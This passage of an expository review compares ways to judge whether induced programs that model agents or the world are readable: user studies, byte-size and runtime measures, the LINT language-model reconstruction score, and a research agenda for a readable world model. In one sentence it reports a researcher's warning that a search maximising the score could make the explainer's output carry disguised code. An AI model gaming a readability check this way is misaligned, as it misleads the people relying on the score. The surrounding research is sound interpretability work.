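Trivedi and colleagues report average improvements of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. These figures average the percentage gains on the three tasks, so they depend heavily on the four-corners task, where the original program scored very low. The average return rose from 0.53 to 0.85 with three edits and 0.94 with five, gains of 61% and 78%. Participants also made the three-edit attempt last, so practice may have helped.

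The original program for the four corners task makes the robot turn right more than two dozen times in a row, then place a marker. Four right turns leave the robot facing its original direction, so most of these turns do nothing. A participant solved the task with three changes, putting the last few lines into a loop that runs four times and makes the robot walk nine squares, place a marker and turn. The participant had to understand the end of the program but could leave the long series of turns alone.

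Participants could also watch an animation of the current program and see its score, so they could improve it partly by trial and error. Trivedi and colleagues didn't test an obfuscated version of the same program, which would have shown how much reading the code helped. The experiment still shows that people with some programming experience can repair short programs of this kind, which would be hard to do with a network's weights.

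Repairing a program also differs from using it as an explanation. If the four-corners program had accurately described a trained network that spins on the spot, the participant's edit would have made it a worse explanation.

### Measuring readability without people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, start from Lipton's notion of simulatability, which covers both how hard it is for a person to work out a policy's action in a given state and how hard it is to read the whole policy. A decision tree with a thousand branches, for example, is tedious to read in full, but working out one action means following only a single path through it.

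Kohler and colleagues measure the first by the time a computer takes to choose an action and the second by the size of the policy in bytes. Before measuring, they "unfold" each policy, rewriting it as plain Python that carries out one operation after another, because a single library call could otherwise hide thousands of calculations. When they skipped this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same scores even if they differed greatly in size.

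They applied the method to policies fitted to trained networks and report conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. They also found that no single type of policy best balanced performance and interpretability on every task.

These measures can compare a tree with a set of formulas, but they don't distinguish good names from bad ones. The heater program takes 134 characters with meaningful names, 91 with arbitrary names, and 44 as a single line, so ranking the versions from shortest to longest puts the one that is easiest for a person to read last. Unfolding would expand the one-line version but wouldn't restore the names, and all three versions do nearly the same calculations. In Kohler and colleagues' example, a policy for driving a car up a hill, the unfolded code uses `s[0]` and `s[1]`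 as the names of its inputs.

### A language model as the reader

Bashir and colleagues replaced the human reader with a language model. Their score, LINT, works in four steps:

1. A language model, the explainer, reads a program and describes it in ordinary language, without programming jargon or a line-by-line account.
2. Another instance, the verifier, checks the description for jargon. If it finds any, the explainer tries again.
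3. A third instance, the reconstructor, reads only the description and the rules of the programming language, and writes a new program.
4. Software runs both programs and measures how similarly they behave.

The reconstructor makes five attempts for each program, and the best one counts. All three roles used GPT-4.

Bashir and colleagues began with ten C programs for familiar problems, such as calculating factorials or playing tic-tac-toe. GPT-4 reconstructed all ten from its own descriptions of them. They also tested winning entries from a contest for obfuscated C code that solve the same problems, and GPT-4 reconstructed none. For the problem of listing the proper subsets of a set, GPT-4 reconstructed the readable program, which took 13 lines, but not the obfuscated one, which took 4.

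They then tested policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and train armies. To make the programs harder to read, they inserted code that doesn't affect the policy's behaviour. The table shows how often the reconstructed policy chose the same action as the original:

| Programs | Original code | Some useless code added | More useless code added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a search algorithm | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
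| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The scores fall as expected, but the baseline is high. A policy picked at random from the other search-generated programs agreed with the original 73.3% of the time, because most actions in the game are routine. By this measure, GPT-4's descriptions of programs with 23 lines of useless code were therefore no better than descriptions of a different program. Its descriptions of the original code were clearly informative. Policies reconstructed from them had the same result as the originals against 84% of opponents, compared with 42% for policies GPT-4 wrote without a description.

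A reconstructed program can get full marks even when the explanation leaves out something important. One policy trains worker units inside a nested loop, which gives this task priority over everything else that costs resources. GPT-4's description lists the numbers of workers and soldiers to train but doesn't mention the priority, and the reconstructed program trains workers in the main loop instead. It still gets full marks because the player can't afford the other options early on, so the program behaves the same in the game. A person who learned the strategy from the description wouldn't learn why it works.

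Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may have more knowledge of strategy games than a program's intended readers, or less knowledge of an unusual programming language. They also advise against having a search maximise the score, because the explainer's output might then contain disguised code. They still consider user studies the gold standard.

Another problem, which has grown since 2023, is that language models can understand programs that people can't. Goworek and colleagues found that language models could decompile a Breakout network from a list of its weights. A capable enough model could give that list a high LINT score, although no person could read it. Developers can easily check which of two versions of a program is more cluttered by using a language model, if the same model reads both. But its score doesn't show whether a person with limited time and memory could understand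 the program, and the gap between what models and people can read will probably widen as models improve.

### Studies with readers since 2025

Few recent studies have given fitted policies to human readers, and most of those used decision trees, formulas or prose instead of induced code.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fits decision trees and linear models to trained game-playing agents. One task tests prediction directly by showing participants a state from an Atari game and the fitted policy, then asking them what the agent will do. However, the fitted policy uses only 16 numbers, which a neural network produces by compressing each image. A rule about one of these numbers is like the heater program with arbitrary names, because the number may not correspond to a ghost or a wall.

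Prediction tests also need a baseline. One of Qian and colleagues' agents took the same action throughout its games of Ms. Pac-Man, so a reader could predict it perfectly after seeing a few moves. In their other task, participants watch clips of the original agent and the fitted policy and rate their trust in each. The ratings may reflect how well the agents play more than how well the participants understand them.

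*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations of two agents in a simulated rescue mission. Participants judged whether each explanation was reasonable and helpful, then chose the agent's next move. But the explanations were in prose, and a person can understand a good description of a policy without being able to read the policy itself.

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) uses programs to schedule jobs and calls them human-readable by design. One of its rules is:

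```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    MWR
```

MWR gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. The paper explains that the rule chooses MWR when many operations are available (AO) and their durations are similar (low ST). This summary is useful, but it leaves out three of the five variables, and a reader needs a glossary to check it. The paper leaves studies with people to future work.

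### Why a search need not produce readable parts

In 2025, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, argued that the problem starts when a method such as Solomonoff's selects programs for predicting the record. A successful program has to represent the state of the world somehow, but it needn't store each concept in its own variable. It could even define a new language and run the real model inside it. Searching over Python code instead of Turing machines doesn't help much, because Python allows this too.

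Fixing a data structure in advance may not make a program understandable, because the search may not use the structure as intended. In the LessWrong example, researchers write the laws of quantum chemistry themselves, and the search chooses only the initial arrangement of the particles and a rule for turning later arrangements into predictions. The search could arrange the particles into a computer that runs a more efficient simulation, and read the predictions from its output. The particles would then be parts of that computer and wouldn't correspond to anything in the world, so the researchers couldn't look at them and find, say, a diamond, even though they wrote the laws.

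The same thing can happen with the heater from the beginning of this account, which supplied 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 units of heat. Suppose an engineer thinks the temperature of the walls matters and gives the program a variable for it, which the search may set and update. The search could return this:

```
wall = 4            # intended: temperature of the walls
at each step:
    heat(wall)
    wall = wall / 2
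```

The program fits all five rows without reading any temperatures. The variable `wall` holds the next amount of heat, so its name is wrong. Preferring short programs doesn't rule this one out, because it is about as simple as the halving rule.

A preference for short programs doesn't necessarily lead to separate, readable parts either. One large program that produces everything is usually shorter than several independent programs because it can share more code. Limiting the length of each function might force the search to divide the work, but several short functions could together form an interpreter, and the real program could then be in the data they receive.

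### Imposing names and modules

People can design the search to favour programs with readable features, and many of the systems already described do this. The π-machine penalises free constants and deep syntax trees. OneLife has a language model write a separate law for each change, and DreamCoder moves common code into functions.

This works best when the language makes the unwanted solution impossible. Convolutional networks, often used for images, apply the same filter at every position, so the filter can't treat the left of a picture differently from the right. In the π-machine's heater program, the search can't change what the variable r measures, because a detector supplies its value. The program also has no memory between steps, so it can't contain anything like the false `wall` variable.

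Names are less reliable when the system learns the values behind them, as with the mislabelled angular velocity in Penkov and Ramamoorthy's pole-balancing agent.

The restrictions that protect r also make the language too limited to express many simple devices. Adding memory lets the language express more systems but also gives the search more unintended ways to use variables.

Another suggestion from the LessWrong discussion is to look for what many well-fitting programs have in common. The two programs for the made-up game of Pong both use the position of the agent's paddle, but only one uses the ball. The trace supports the part they share, and readers should be wary of the rest.

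### A proposal for a readable model of the world

*Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) proposes building a much larger world model, with enough knowledge to help solve problems such as AI alignment but without an agent that acts on it. People could read the model because it would be in a symbolic language. Ruthenis compares the effort of understanding it to that of understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

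The argument that readers can understand the programs is based on how people understand other complex systems. A person can keep only a few things in mind at once, but people understand cells, economies and large programs by dividing them into parts and learning each part in terms of earlier ones. Ruthenis concludes that the world itself can be described in "locally simple" steps, each of which is easy once the previous ones are clear.

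Ruthenis argues that a layered description of this kind is also the shortest, because each shared fact appears in it only once. A powerful enough compression process should therefore find it. To make the result readable, the process would measure length in a language that people know, such as Python. If another language suited the world better, the process would first have to define it in Python, and the shortest definition should again consist of simple steps. A neural network would be a long definition because every weight adds to the length.

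Favoring shorter programs could also make the code harder to read, as in the one-line heater program and the obfuscated C code. Ruthenis expects some loss of readability and thinks practical adjustments can deal with it. The LessWrong argument about large programs is a more serious challenge, because if it is right, the shortest description might not have a layered structure.

Ruthenis also claims that readability would add only a fixed amount of computation, since any general-purpose language can interpret any other. But the invariance theorem behind this argument is about the length of programs, not how long it takes to find them, which is the hard part. Ruthenis's other evidence is that human brains build such models with a reasonable amount of computation. The proposal also allows the search to use neural networks, as long as its output is symbolic.

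One commenter, who works on related topics, objected that the plan seems to require "a major revolution in or even a complete solution to program induction". They pointed out that program induction researchers have used neural methods and layered representations for years. They asked what the new approach would be and whether the theory behind it had produced any practical algorithms.

Ruthenis replied that a problem can look impossible from one field and manageable from another, just as travelling at 120 km/h would have seemed to require a revolution in horse breeding before cars existed. This answers the claim that the goal must be out of reach, but it doesn't identify a method for reaching it. Ruthenis offered to give further reasons in private messages, partly to avoid publishing methods that could also make AI systems more powerful.

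Ruthenis hopes to finish in three to five years, but says work on one of the three main subproblems, dividing raw data into suitable datasets, has barely begun. Researchers could test the idea of locally simple steps much sooner on a small system. They could teach readers the definitions in order and check after each one whether the readers can predict what the next piece of code will do.
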